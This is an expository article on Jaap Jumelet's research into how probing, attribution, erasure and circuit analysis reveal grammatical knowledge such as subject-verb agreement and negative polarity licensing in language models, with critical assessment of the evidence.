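# Jaap Jumelet's views on what probing and attribution reveal about language models

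## Jaap Jumelet's work and the methods it compares

Jaap Jumelet is a computational linguist at the University of Groningen who studies what language models know about grammar and how reliable the methods for finding out are. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict a word from the words around it. Nobody writes rules of grammar into it, but its predictions mostly follow them. Since 2018, Jumelet has tried in his papers to work out what in the network is responsible for this.

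Jumelet has worked with both kinds of language model, causal and masked. A causal model predicts the next word from the words before it, and can generate text by adding one predicted word at a time, as chatbots do. A masked model predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The usual architecture also changed during his career. His earliest papers concern LSTMs, which process a sentence word by word and keep a running summary of it. Most of his later ones concern Transformers, in which attention heads let each position draw directly on other words in the text.

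### From formal grammar to neural networks

Jumelet took his first degree in artificial intelligence in Utrecht. In his PhD thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet (2024) recalls that the programme had far more Prolog and Haskell (programming languages close to logic and mathematics) than Python, and that it taught theories of syntax and meaning based on proof systems and set theory. He liked this approach immediately but was puzzled by how little contact it had with deep learning, which was gaining ground at the same time.

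During Jumelet's master's in Amsterdam, Dieuwke Hupkes discussed a paper on verb agreement in one of his courses. He contacted her, and their joint work appeared in 2018 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural networks for language that he later helped to organise. He stayed in Amsterdam for his doctorate, supervised by Willem Zuidema and co-supervised by Raquel Fernández, and defended his thesis on 10 December 2024. TU Delft's *Three EurAI awards awarded to Benelux AI researchers* (2026) reported that the thesis won the 2025 dissertation award of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence, which had 17 entries from 12 countries.

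He moved from Amsterdam to InCLow, Arianna Bisazza's group in Groningen, whose page *Jaap Jumelet* lists him as a postdoc. There he studies language acquisition and typology, the comparison of languages by their structure. He still gave Groningen as his affiliation in a conference paper from autumn 2026.

In the preface to his thesis, Jumelet welcomes the attention interpretability now gets, but regrets that the commercial interests of big technology companies seem to drive the field more than concern for ethical and fair use.

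In early work, Jumelet (2020) presented *diagNNose*, an open-source library that brings together methods he thought worth comparing. It runs three kinds of analysis on the same model: tests on pairs of sentences, probes, and attributions. The library extracts and stores a model's activations, the numbers its units take on as it processes a sentence, so that a researcher can run several analyses without extracting them again. It handles LSTMs and Transformers through the same interface.

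### Four methods and one verb

A bank might want to interpret a neural network to find out whether it discriminates, and an engineer to find out whether it will work reliably on new data. Jumelet mentions fairness and trustworthiness but says his own reason is mainly analytical. He wants to determine what a model has learned about a phenomenon, and he needs tools that accurately translate this into terms a person can follow.

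Jumelet organizes the tools using a scheme that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed in 1976 for studying information-processing systems, including the brain. The computational level covers what a system does and what problem it solves. The algorithmic level covers the procedure it follows and the representations that procedure works on. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure, which in a neural network are its neurons, attention heads and the connections between them.

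The running example comes from the paper that Hupkes taught. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used sentences that begin like "The keys to the cabinet" and stop before the verb. The verb has to be "are" to agree with "keys", but the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular and suggests "is". Linguists call such a noun an agreement attractor. An LSTM trained specifically to predict whether the verb was singular or plural made errors in only 0.83% of cases overall, but in about 6% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor. A network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder sentences. They concluded that word prediction alone was not enough to learn the rule, but results from later models have overturned that conclusion.

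#### The minimal pair

The simplest check needs no access to the inside of the model. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one of them grammatical and the other not: "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is". The model passes if

P(are | The keys to the cabinet) > P(is | The keys to the cabinet).

For a masked model, the researcher hides the verb and compares the two probabilities the model assigns in its place. This is a test at Marr's computational level, and Jumelet relies on it in much of the thesis.

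Jumelet ran seven sentence patterns of this kind on four models, and all four were perfect on short sentences such as "The athletes approve". They made mistakes when a person's name came between a plural subject and its verb, as in "The women near John remember". BERT, a masked Transformer, chose the right verb in 88.4% of these cases and an LSTM in 68.9%. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, scored 65.9%, and DistilRoBERTa, a smaller network trained to imitate RoBERTa, scored 32.4%. DistilRoBERTa scored 85.3% when the intervening noun was an ordinary one like "table", but these scores don't explain why it did worse with names.

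A pass can be just as hard to interpret. A model that always made the verb agree with the first noun would get "The keys to the cabinet are" right even if it had no representation of grammatical subjects. To rule that out, researchers need sentences where the shortcut fails. Linzen and his co-authors built some by changing one word. The verb agrees with "toys" after "The toys of the boy" but with "boy" after "The toys that the boy".

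Results also depend on the scoring method. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested six families of models on minimal pairs in 101 languages. When they compared the probabilities of the two sentences directly, the largest models, before any training to follow instructions, averaged 81.9%. When they instead prompted the models to choose the grammatical sentence, the average fell to 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. For Llama 3, it fell from 80.9% to 54.5%. Someone who had used only prompting would have concluded that Llama 3 had learned almost nothing about agreement in most languages.

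#### The probe

At the algorithmic level, a researcher wants to know how the model keeps track of "keys" being plural. A probe, or diagnostic classifier, is a small classifier trained on the model's activations to test whether a given property can be predicted from them. To build one for grammatical number, the researcher runs many singular and plural nouns through the model, records the activations, and trains the classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks which side of a threshold the total falls on. If it also correctly sorts nouns it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about number, and the weights indicate which units contribute most to the distinction.

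Jumelet stresses that a probe's high accuracy does not show that the model uses this information when it picks the verb. His library therefore lets a researcher train a second probe on random labels as a control. If the second probe does nearly as well, the first probe's success may be due more to the classifier than to the model.

#### The attribution score

In 2020 Jumelet also argued that probing can find a property inside a model but cannot explain how the model turns its input into a prediction. Feature attribution is meant to explain this by dividing a prediction into scores for how much each input word contributed. In the thesis's illustration, "keys" gets a positive score for the prediction "are", and "cabinet" gets a negative one.

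Most attribution methods remove a word by replacing it with a neutral stand-in, called the baseline, and measure how the prediction changes. The effect of removing one word depends on which others are still there. To account for this, the Shapley value, an idea from game theory that many of these methods approximate, averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added.

In an invented example, the model's preference for "are" over "is" is 0 when the baseline replaces both nouns, 3 with only "keys" present, −1 with only "cabinet", and 1 with both. Adding "keys" first raises the preference by 3, and adding it after "cabinet" raises it by 2, so "keys" gets the average, 2.5. Adding "cabinet" lowers the preference by 1 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes after "keys", so it gets −1.5. The scores add up to 1, the preference in the full sentence. Two words take four measurements,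 but twenty take more than a million, so practical methods approximate the scores.

Jumelet used attributions to follow up DistilRoBERTa's failures. For "The athletes above Barbara", with the verb hidden, the model gave "approves" a higher score than the correct "approve". In the breakdown, "athletes" contributed too little to outweigh the negative contributions from the rest of the input. If the breakdown is right, it is a more useful diagnosis than a score of 32.4%. Jumelet pointed out that the contributions sum to the model's actual output, and argued that this warrants a certain degree of faithfulness. But the sum only weakly supports the breakdown, because in the invented example 3 and −2 also sum to 1, as do countless other pairs. Different attribution methods do divide the same prediction differently, and by 2024 Jumelet was calling their disagreement a pressing issue.

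#### The circuit

Mechanistic interpretability explains a model at the implementational level, through its own parts. Its best-known product is the circuit, a small set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. Jumelet illustrates the idea in his thesis with a circuit that picks up the number of the subject, "keys", and suppresses that of "cabinet", the noun between the subject and the verb. He labels this circuit fictional and adds that mechanistic methods play no important role in the thesis.

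In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) traced subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, largely to one attention head. The head produces a signal for whether the subject is singular or plural, which a few later neurons respond to. The signal is the same in English and Spanish. When they extracted it from English sentences and added it while the model processed Spanish ones, the model's verbs changed from singular to plural.

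In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) analyzed individual neurons, using "The keys to the cabinet" as their example. They isolated 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and strengthen the signal for its grammatical number. The head carries that signal to the position where the verb should come, and the other eight neurons adjust the probabilities of the verb forms there.

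Yao and colleagues tested the circuit by changing its activations and measuring the log probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. This gap averaged 3.48 in the untouched model. Replacing the activations of the circuit's 19 parts with average values reduced it by 78%, to 0.76. They also ran the model on one sentence while giving the circuit the activations from a matching sentence whose subject has the opposite number. The gap changed to −2.29, meaning the model gave the wrong verb a higher probability. Swapping the subject itself would have changed the gap to −3.48, so the circuit produced 83% of that change. Yao and colleagues do not regard the circuit as the complete mechanism, and they chose some of the neurons by hand. They also do not describe any of the parts as suppressing "cabinet", which was half of the thesis's sketch.

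They also followed the model through its training, and the results show why Marr's distinction is useful. Pythia-1b handled 99.0% of the pairs correctly after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, and 94.8% at the end. Early on, two attention heads in layer 15 carried the signal, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Minimal-pair tests at step 2,000 and at the end would have shown the slight decline in accuracy but not this change in the heads.

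### Faithful and plausible explanations

An attribution that gives "keys" a high score and "cabinet" a low one looks right to anyone who knows English grammar. This calls for caution, because the reader is checking the explanation against English grammar when it is supposed to describe the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which the thesis cites on this point, distinguish two qualities of explanations that are often conflated. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces a human reader, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its prediction. It can have either quality without the other. For example, a text generator attached to a model and trained on human-written explanations will produce sensible-sounding output, but nothing ties that output to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that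 a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

Jumelet faces a different danger because he wants to learn whether a model has grasped a piece of grammar. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would only show him the grammar he already knew. He cannot simply check the explanation against the truth because, as he observes, researchers would not need interpretability if they knew a model's inner workings.

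He points to two ways of making some progress on the problem. One is to intervene by changing or erasing something inside the model and seeing whether its predictions change accordingly. Yao and colleagues used an attribution method to find candidate neurons, then relied on a neuron only if tampering with it shifted the model's verb prediction. The other is to train a model on a task or data designed so that the researcher largely knows beforehand which cues the model must rely on, and then check whether the explanation identifies those cues.

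## Whether a model uses the information that a probe finds

A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from a model's activations, but the model's predictions may not depend on that property. Willem Zuidema writes on his University of Amsterdam research page that researchers usually take a probe's success as evidence that the model encodes the information in order to perform its task. The claim that the information serves the task is the doubtful part, and Jumelet's papers have approached it in several ways.

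### Probing for the scope of a negation

Jumelet's first paper was about negative polarity items (NPIs), words such as "any" and "ever" that are acceptable only in certain environments. "He didn't buy any books" is fine, but "He did buy any books" is not. The "n't" that makes "any" acceptable is called its licensor, and the part of the sentence where the licensor has this effect is called the licensor's scope.

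In *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, Jumelet and Hupkes (2018) collected about 112,000 sentences from Google Books in which "not", "n't", "never" or "nobody" licenses a form of "any". They ran 32,000 of them through an LSTM that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia. They then used a linear probe on the network's last layer to assign each word one of five labels: before the scope, licensor, inside the scope, negative polarity item (NPI), or after the scope.

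The probe labelled 89.7% of words correctly. The same kind of classifier, trained on averaged GloVe vectors, which represent each word the same way in every sentence, reached 72.5%. In a set of 3,000 sentences, the probe got every word right in 56.8% of them and the GloVe classifier in 22.1%. The LSTM's activations therefore contain information about scope that the words alone do not supply.

Jumelet and Hupkes kept the probe linear because the layer that turns the LSTM's activations into word probabilities is also linear, so it could pick up whatever a linear probe can. But they did not test whether it does. In a separate experiment, they showed that the model gives "any" a much lower probability when the licensor is removed, but they did not link this drop to the pattern the probe found.

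### Splitting a prediction into its sources

A year later, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, criticised probing for a different reason. They called it "hypothesis-driven", because the researcher has to decide beforehand what to look for. Testing each new hypothesis about each linguistic pattern then takes more training and computation. They called attribution "data-driven", because it divides up a prediction without the researcher first choosing a property. Their own attribution method, Generalised Contextual Decomposition, still lets the researcher include some hypotheses.

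The method starts with a phrase in focus, such as "the boys" in "The boys near the car greet". It writes each state of the LSTM as a sum of two parts: β, which comes from the phrase, and γ, which comes from everything else. At the end of the sentence, the score of a candidate verb is

z = Dβ + Dγ + b,

where D holds the output weights and b is a constant for that verb. Dβ is the phrase's contribution.

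A phrase's contribution is hard to isolate because an LSTM multiplies values that depend on different parts of the input. At each word, a "forget gate" multiplies the old memory to set how much of it remains, and an "input gate" does the same for new material. The gates depend on the phrase, on the other words, and on intercepts, which are constants that the network adds whatever the input. The method uses Shapley values to split each gate into these three portions. Multiplying the forget gate's three portions by the old memory's two parts gives six products, and multiplying the input gate's three portions by the new material's three gives nine more. The researcher has to decide which of these fifteen products count as part of the phrase's contribution.

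Whether a product counts as inside is sometimes debatable. The number of the verb depends on "boys", but the words "near the car" help to determine when the model should use that information. Jumelet and colleagues therefore counted a product as inside if the phrase supplied the content and other words supplied the gate, but not the other way round, whereas the earlier version of the method had counted neither. They also tried counting only what stems from the intercepts, or excluding every product with an intercept. Each choice is a hypothesis about where the prediction comes from, and researchers can try another without retraining the model.

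They applied this to verb agreement. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the correct verb form got the higher score, first from the whole model and then from selected parts of the computation.

| Sentences | Whole model | Subject's part | Intercepts' part | Subject's part without intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, no other noun | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| Plural subject, no other noun | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
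| Singular subject, plural noun before the verb | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural subject, singular noun before the verb | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |

The intercepts alone nearly always favour a singular verb, so a plural verb needs evidence, which the subject provides. Jumelet and his co-authors call this default reasoning, meaning that the singular is built into the weights and the model departs from it when the sentence contains evidence for a plural. The plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text as the singular forms, so frequency does not explain the default.

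Pronouns show why Jumelet and his co-authors wanted more than the model's output. In "The monk liked the nun, because she was always nice to him", the sentence could just as well have continued with "he" after "because". Since both pronouns are acceptable, comparing their probabilities cannot show whether the model connects "she" with "nun". The decomposition can at least address that question. In sentences with one clearly male and one clearly female noun, the female noun contributed more to "she" and the male noun more to "he".

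The default here was masculine, as the intercepts alone favoured "he" in every sentence. The whole model preferred "he" in only 1.2% of cases when both nouns were clearly female, but in 84.6% when both were stereotypically female jobs, such as "nurse" and "housekeeper". In this case the default was also the more common form, as "he" occurred nearly four times as often as "she" in the training text.

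A footnote in the paper describes a change in method that matters a good deal for how to read these numbers. The earlier version always put the intercept first when it averaged over the orders in which terms could be added. Jumelet and his co-authors discovered the effect of this only after reviewers had read the paper. They switched to averaging over all orders and printed both sets of results. For the simplest singular sentences, the score without intercepts rose from 7.7% to 69.7%, but singular verbs depended more on the intercepts than plural ones under both conventions.

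Jumelet and colleagues' claim of a "strong causal relation" between plural subjects and verbs is too strong, because they never changed anything in the network. They ran it on the full sentence and then added up selected terms from that run. They could have intervened by setting the intercepts to zero and running the network again, which would also have changed the other terms. The change from 7.7% to 69.7% came from splitting the same computation differently, so these percentages partly reflect the choice of how to split it. The singular default is a plausible account of the mechanism, but it still needs to be tested with an intervention.

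### Monotonicity and the word "any"

In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (2021), Jumelet, Denić and colleagues returned to NPIs and tried to connect a probe directly to the model's predictions. The study became a chapter of Jumelet's thesis.

Linguists have long noticed that NPIs tend to be acceptable in downward monotone environments, where a statement with a general term implies the same statement with a more specific one. For example, "Mary didn't eat cookies" implies "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies". Without the negation, the environment is upward monotone, and "Mary ate chocolate cookies" implies "Mary ate cookies". People's judgments about these inferences also predict how acceptable they find an NPI in the same place. The study tested whether language models also connect monotonicity with NPI acceptability.

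The models were LSTMs trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia, and the test sentences covered nine kinds of environment. Each came in a downward monotone version, where an NPI is acceptable, and a nearly identical upward monotone one, where it is not. The study had five steps.

1. **Probing.** A linear probe had to tell the two versions apart from the activations just before the NPI. It was right 97% of the time. To check that it had not simply learned nine separate distinctions, the researchers trained probes on eight environments and tested them on the ninth. Accuracy ranged from 66% to 97%, so much of the encoding is shared, but not all of it.

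2. **Testing the predictions.** The model passed if it gave the NPI a higher probability in the downward monotone version. For example, "ever" should be more likely after "Did the boy" than after "The boy did". Accuracy ranged from 72% to 93%.

3. **Comparing weights.** The model has a list of output weights for each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary, which it uses to turn activations into a score for that word. The probe has a list of the same length. The researchers ranked all 50,000 words by how similar their weights were to the probe's, and looked up eleven NPIs. Their median rank was 9. Even if they had filled the first eleven places, it would have been 6.

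4. **Retraining without NPIs.** The probe might merely have detected that an NPI was likely to come next. The researchers therefore removed every sentence containing any of 40 NPI expressions from the training text and trained new models from scratch. A probe on these models still reached 95%. They had learned to distinguish the environments without ever seeing an NPI.

5. **Retraining without NPIs in one environment.** The original models might also have memorised which words go together, such as "rarely" and "any". For each environment, the researchers trained models on text without the sentences in which it licensed an NPI. They removed sentences like "Mary rarely ate any cookies" but kept "Mary rarely ate cookies". Then they repeated steps 2 and 3.

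Steps 4 and 5 are examples of filtered corpus training, which Jumelet and others later applied to many more constructions. The table shows the results by environment. Each arrow goes from the result for models trained on the full text to the result for models trained on text without NPIs in that environment. The ranks come from a separate probe for each environment, and chance would give a rank of about 25,000.

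| Environment | Probe trained on the other eight | NPI test | Median NPI rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs ("rarely") | 93% | 88% → 81% | 14 → 35 |
| Conditionals ("if") | 81% | 80% → 65% | 1,121 → 6,634 |
| Negative determiners ("no") | 97% | 93% → 89% | 16 → 622 |
| Sentence negation ("not") | 91% | 82% → 69% | 28 → 1,152 |
| "Only" | 94% | 84% → 74% | 449 → 1,418 |
| Quantifiers ("every") | 78% | 79% → 69% | 206 → 1,509 |
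| Embedded questions ("whether") | 93% | 85% → 83% | 82 → 297 |
| Simple questions ("Did the boy…") | 80% | 72% → 68% | 14,124 → 28,670 |
| Superlatives ("oldest") | 66% | 76% → 72% | 1,248 → 3,288 |

Jumelet and colleagues describe the drops as slight and conclude that the connection is robust. That seems fair for adverbs and embedded questions but generous for other environments. The rank for sentence negation went from 28 to 1,152, and accuracy on conditionals fell by 15 points. But results for every environment except simple questions stayed much better than chance on both measures, although the models had been trained without any NPIs in that environment.

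The clear failure is simple questions, whose rank was poor even with the full training text and fell to chance after filtering. The paper attributes this to the fact that no single word such as "not" licenses an NPI in a question, which depends on the structure of the whole sentence. The test sentences may also have contributed, because "Did the boy" and "The boy did" end in different words, so a probe can separate them without using any information about questions. Yet the filtered models still passed the NPI test for simple questions 68% of the time, so they must have been using some cue that the ranking did not pick up.

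*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applied the hold-out design of the first step to models such as Llama-3.1-8B, training probes for grammaticality on some sets of sentences and testing them on others. It found encodings of grammaticality that generalise across languages. This makes it less likely that the probe relies on a quirk of one dataset, but it is still only evidence about what can be decoded.

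### Changing the activations or changing the training data

In his thesis, Jumelet points to methods that erase a decodable concept from a model's activations to find out whether the concept plays a role in predictions. He also describes his filtered-training studies as causal. These are interventions too, but they change the training data, so they test what a model needs in order to learn something rather than what it relies on once trained.

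*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), one of the studies Jumelet cites for erasure, instead used a probe to correct an LSTM's record of whether the subject was singular or plural. The researchers paused the network after the subject, adjusted its activations to move the probe's prediction slightly towards the correct answer, and let the network continue. Its accuracy on verb agreement rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. This is good evidence that the network uses the directions the probe found.

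In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues erased information from BERT's representations. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes on what was left until no probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

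A probe identified a word's coarse part of speech with 92.3% accuracy. Erasing that information cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while the random control cut it only to 89.7%. A probe also identified whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing, but erasing that information left word prediction accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.2% compared with 94.0% before. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much erasure reduced word prediction accuracy.

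This is the clearest evidence that decodable information can go unused, though it applies to the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasing the boundaries did lower its accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points.

Erasure has since become more precise. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. A linear classifier's average loss is never lower than it would be if each example were replaced by the average of its class, so when those averages are equal, the classifier cannot tell the classes apart. The method makes the averages equal in a single step while changing the activations as little as possible.

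Even with this guarantee, the rest of the network is not linear and could still use differences between classes that leave their averages equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can carry some information about how to rank examples after the classes' averages have been made equal. Erasure can also remove too much, because properties overlap. If predictions get worse, the cause may be the loss of something that merely correlates with the target.

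The monotonicity study did not include such a test. The retrained models show that an LSTM can learn the distinction without NPIs, but because they are different models, they don't show that the original relies on monotonicity when it predicts "any". To show that, the researchers would have had to erase information about monotonicity from the original model's activations and repeat the NPI test.

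Comparing the weights partly fills this gap. The model scores a word by multiplying the activations by the word's output weights, summing the results and adding a constant. If the probe's weights point in nearly the same direction as those for "any", then moving the activations in the probe's direction must raise the score of "any". An ordinary probe result gives no such guarantee. But a rank of 9 only means that NPIs were closer to the probe than most other words were. It does not show how close they were, or how much of the model's preference for "any" comes from that direction.

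It is also unclear what the direction represents. The original models learned to predict NPIs in the same environments that the probe had to identify, so the probe may have found little more than "an NPI could come next". Step 4 shows that the environments remain distinguishable in models trained without NPIs, but those models have no learned weights for NPIs to compare with the probe. Step 5 is more persuasive because the weights for NPIs still lined up with the probe for adverbs like "rarely", even though the filtered training data contained no NPIs following such adverbs.

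Jumelet and colleagues themselves raise a more basic doubt about whether the models have learned which inferences are valid in these environments or some other property that the environments share. None of the five steps tests whether a model treats "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies" as following from "Mary didn't eat cookies". Jumelet raised this open question again in his thesis three years later. The study supports the claim that language models group these environments together and draw on much of that grouping when they predict NPIs, but the title's claim that they "use monotonicity" goes further than the evidence.

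### Knowledge that a model cannot state

Asking a chatbot seems to be another way to find out what it knows. Chen and Jumelet also compared sentence probabilities with prompting in models after post-training, the stage that teaches them to follow instructions. They call the difference between the two scores the inarticulate gap.

On average, the largest model in each family scored 78.3% when judged by the probabilities it assigned and 69.6% when asked directly. The gap was 21.9 points for Llama 3 and 19.8 for TinyAya, a small multilingual model. These models have information about agreement that affects the probabilities they assign but does not reliably affect their answers to direct questions. This differs from the usual worry about probes, which is that they find information that never affects the output.

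Chen and Jumelet conclude that the gap is measurable only in languages with plenty of training text. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, it was 22.8 points in the seven best-resourced languages and 3.5 in the least-resourced ones. The model's probabilities were already close to guessing in the least-resourced languages, so the small gap there reflects its limited knowledge of them. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the gaps were 3.8 and 4.7 points, so the contrast between the two groups had disappeared.

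The same models showed a gap before post-training, so post-training is not the only cause. Languages with a large gap before post-training tended to have a large one afterwards. Gemma 4 did not have this problem, and scored 6.2 points higher when asked than when measured by its probabilities.

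## Testing whether an explanation is faithful when the true rules are known

Attribution methods often disagree about which words mattered for a prediction, and ordinary text offers no way to decide between them. If a method finds no trace of a grammatical rule in a language model, the model may not have learned the rule, or the method may have missed it. In his thesis, Jumelet adds that the linguist may be wrong to assume that fluent English requires the rule. To narrow these possibilities down, he and Willem Zuidema trained models on artificial languages whose rules they knew exactly.

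### From single words to pairs

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) argued in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* that scores for single words hide how words combine, which is largely what grammar is about. In the earlier invented example, "keys" alone raised the preference for "are" by 3 and "cabinet" alone lowered it by 1. With both words present, the preference was 1 rather than 2, the sum of the separate effects. The difference of −1 is a feature interaction, an effect that comes from the two words together. The Shapley value splits this difference equally between the words, giving 2.5 for "keys" and −1.5 for "cabinet", and these scores no longer show that there was an interaction.

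Measuring interactions requires deciding how to remove a word. Deleting it can leave an ungrammatical string, so most methods replace it with a baseline. A static baseline is always the same, for example a vector of zeros or the padding symbol used to fill up short inputs. These rarely appear in the middle of a sentence, and models may behave erratically when they do. The alternative is to sample many replacements and average the results. An observational baseline samples words that fit the rest of the sentence, so "door" in "She opened the door" would mostly be replaced by other things that people open. An interventional baseline ignores the rest of the sentence and might replace "door" with "of". Its defenders argue that removing a word should break the ties to the rest of the sentence that observational sampling preserves.

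The researcher also has to decide how to measure a word's influence. Group ablation removes words i and j together and records the change in the model's output v:

Γ(i, j) = v(all words) − v(all words except i and j).

The Shapley value of a single word i is

φ(i) = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! × (v(S with i) − v(S)),

where n is the number of words, the sum runs over every set S of other words, and s is the size of S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. For pairs, the Shapley Interaction Index takes a similar average of

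v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S),

which is zero whenever the two effects simply add up. The Shapley-Taylor index is a close relative.

Other methods use the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measure how the effect of a tiny change to one input depends on another. Integrated Hessians adds up these derivatives along a path from the baseline to the real input. Archipelago does the opposite of group ablation, keeping only the chosen words and replacing everything else.

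### Models trained to perfection

Jumelet and Zuidema tested combinations of these methods and baselines on grey-box models, whose training task largely determines which cues they must use. They generated strings from small probabilistic grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules with probabilities, and corrupted some by changing one symbol. They then trained an LSTM with one layer of 20 units to tell well-formed strings from corrupted ones until it reached 100% accuracy on both the training strings and new ones. They reasoned that a shortcut would fail on some strings, so a perfect model must rely on the rules. A faithful method should therefore find the strongest interactions between the symbols that the rules connect.

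They scored this with the Average Relative Rank. For each symbol, they ranked its interactions with the other symbols and noted the correct partner's rank. The score is 1 if the partner always comes first and 0 if it always comes last, and random interactions give about 0.5.

The invented string "({})" illustrates the calculation. A perfect model outputs 1 for it because it is well formed. The baseline replaces each round bracket with a curly one and vice versa. Swapping just one of the outer brackets breaks the string, but swapping both gives "{{}}", which is well formed. With the inner brackets unchanged, the interaction between the outer ones is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Swapping the first two brackets gives "{(})", which is malformed, so their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The Shapley Interaction Index averages over all ways of swapping the remaining brackets, which gives matched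 brackets a score of 4/3 and all other pairs 1/3, so the Average Relative Rank is 1. The ordinary Shapley value of every bracket is 0, so scores for single symbols would not show which brackets match.

The printed formula for group ablation does the reverse on this string, giving 0 to matched brackets and 1 to other pairs. But the paper reports a perfect score for group ablation with this baseline, so the experiment probably used a different sign or calculation.

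The simplest language had one rule, that the first two symbols must be identical, as in "aabcb". The table shows how well five methods ranked the interaction between those two symbols. The first two columns of scores show averages over many baselines drawn from well-formed or corrupted strings.

| Method | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings | Zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
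| Shapley Interaction Index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Group ablation | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Archipelago | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The harder language consisted of nested brackets of two types, like the invented string. No method scored above 0.68 with the zero baseline. With the baseline that swaps bracket types, group ablation and both Shapley indices scored 1.00 to two decimals, but this baseline depends on knowing the language, and English has no obvious equivalent. Both Shapley indices scored 0.99 with the observational baseline, which needs only the training data.

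Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians "consistently fail" to retrieve the correct interactions. The methods' best scores on the bracket task, 0.55 and 0.84, fit that conclusion, but each method scored 1.00 on the identity rule with one baseline. The results better support the narrower conclusion that a method can be called faithful only for a specified baseline.

### From brackets to English

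They then turned to a RoBERTa model trained further to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. Nobody knows which rules this model follows, so they used a parser to link each word to the word it depends on grammatically, called its parent. The score now measured how highly each word's interaction with its parent ranked. They kept to sentences of at most 14 words because the computation needed for the Shapley indices doubles with each added word.

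The table compares the three baselines used in both experiments. Each arrow goes from the score on brackets to the score on English.

| Baseline | Group ablation | Shapley Interaction Index | Shapley-Taylor index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.56 → 0.75 | 0.58 → 0.74 |
| Symbols or words sampled one by one | 0.82 → 0.52 | 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.88 → 0.70 |
| Symbols or words sampled together | 0.94 → 0.49 | 0.92 → 0.70 | 0.95 → 0.66 |

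The order of the baselines reversed between brackets and English for all three methods. Zeros were the worst choice for brackets but the best of the three for English, so the bracket experiment would have been a poor basis for choosing a baseline for RoBERTa. Only group ablation with the padding symbol, at 0.76, did better than the Shapley Interaction Index with zeros.

It is unclear whether an attribution method that is faithful in a small artificial setting stays faithful in a large model of natural language. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the Attribution Generalisation problem. They say their result could mean either that tests on formal languages don't predict how the methods behave on English, or that the tests predict this well and RoBERTa relies less on grammatical dependencies than expected. They also warn that it would be premature to dismiss artificial tests.

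The experiment cannot separate these readings, because scoring interactions against a parser's output tests whether they match a linguist's expectations, which is closer to testing plausibility than faithfulness. The reading that RoBERTa relies less on dependencies has some support, since the match between interactions and dependencies correlated only weakly (0.14) with the model's acceptability predictions. But this weak correlation does not explain why the order of the baselines reversed.

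### What perfect accuracy guarantees

A perfect score shows only that a model's answers are right, though the grey-box argument assumes it also reveals how the model works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation, and the researchers found many different parts of a network that each computed the function perfectly, and more than one algorithm that matched its internal states under intervention. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) suggests that models can also handle bracket languages in different ways. Transformers can predict brackets almost optimally with attention patterns that look nothing like a stack of the brackets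 still open, which would be a natural way to check them.

This matters less for group ablation and the Shapley indices than it would for a claim about circuits. Both methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they would give the same scores to two models that produce the same answers by different means, as long as the answers also agree on the altered inputs. The accuracy test did not cover all of those inputs. The corrupted bracket strings contained one wrong bracket, but swapping several brackets can produce strings with many errors. Vectors of zeros don't correspond to any string in the language.

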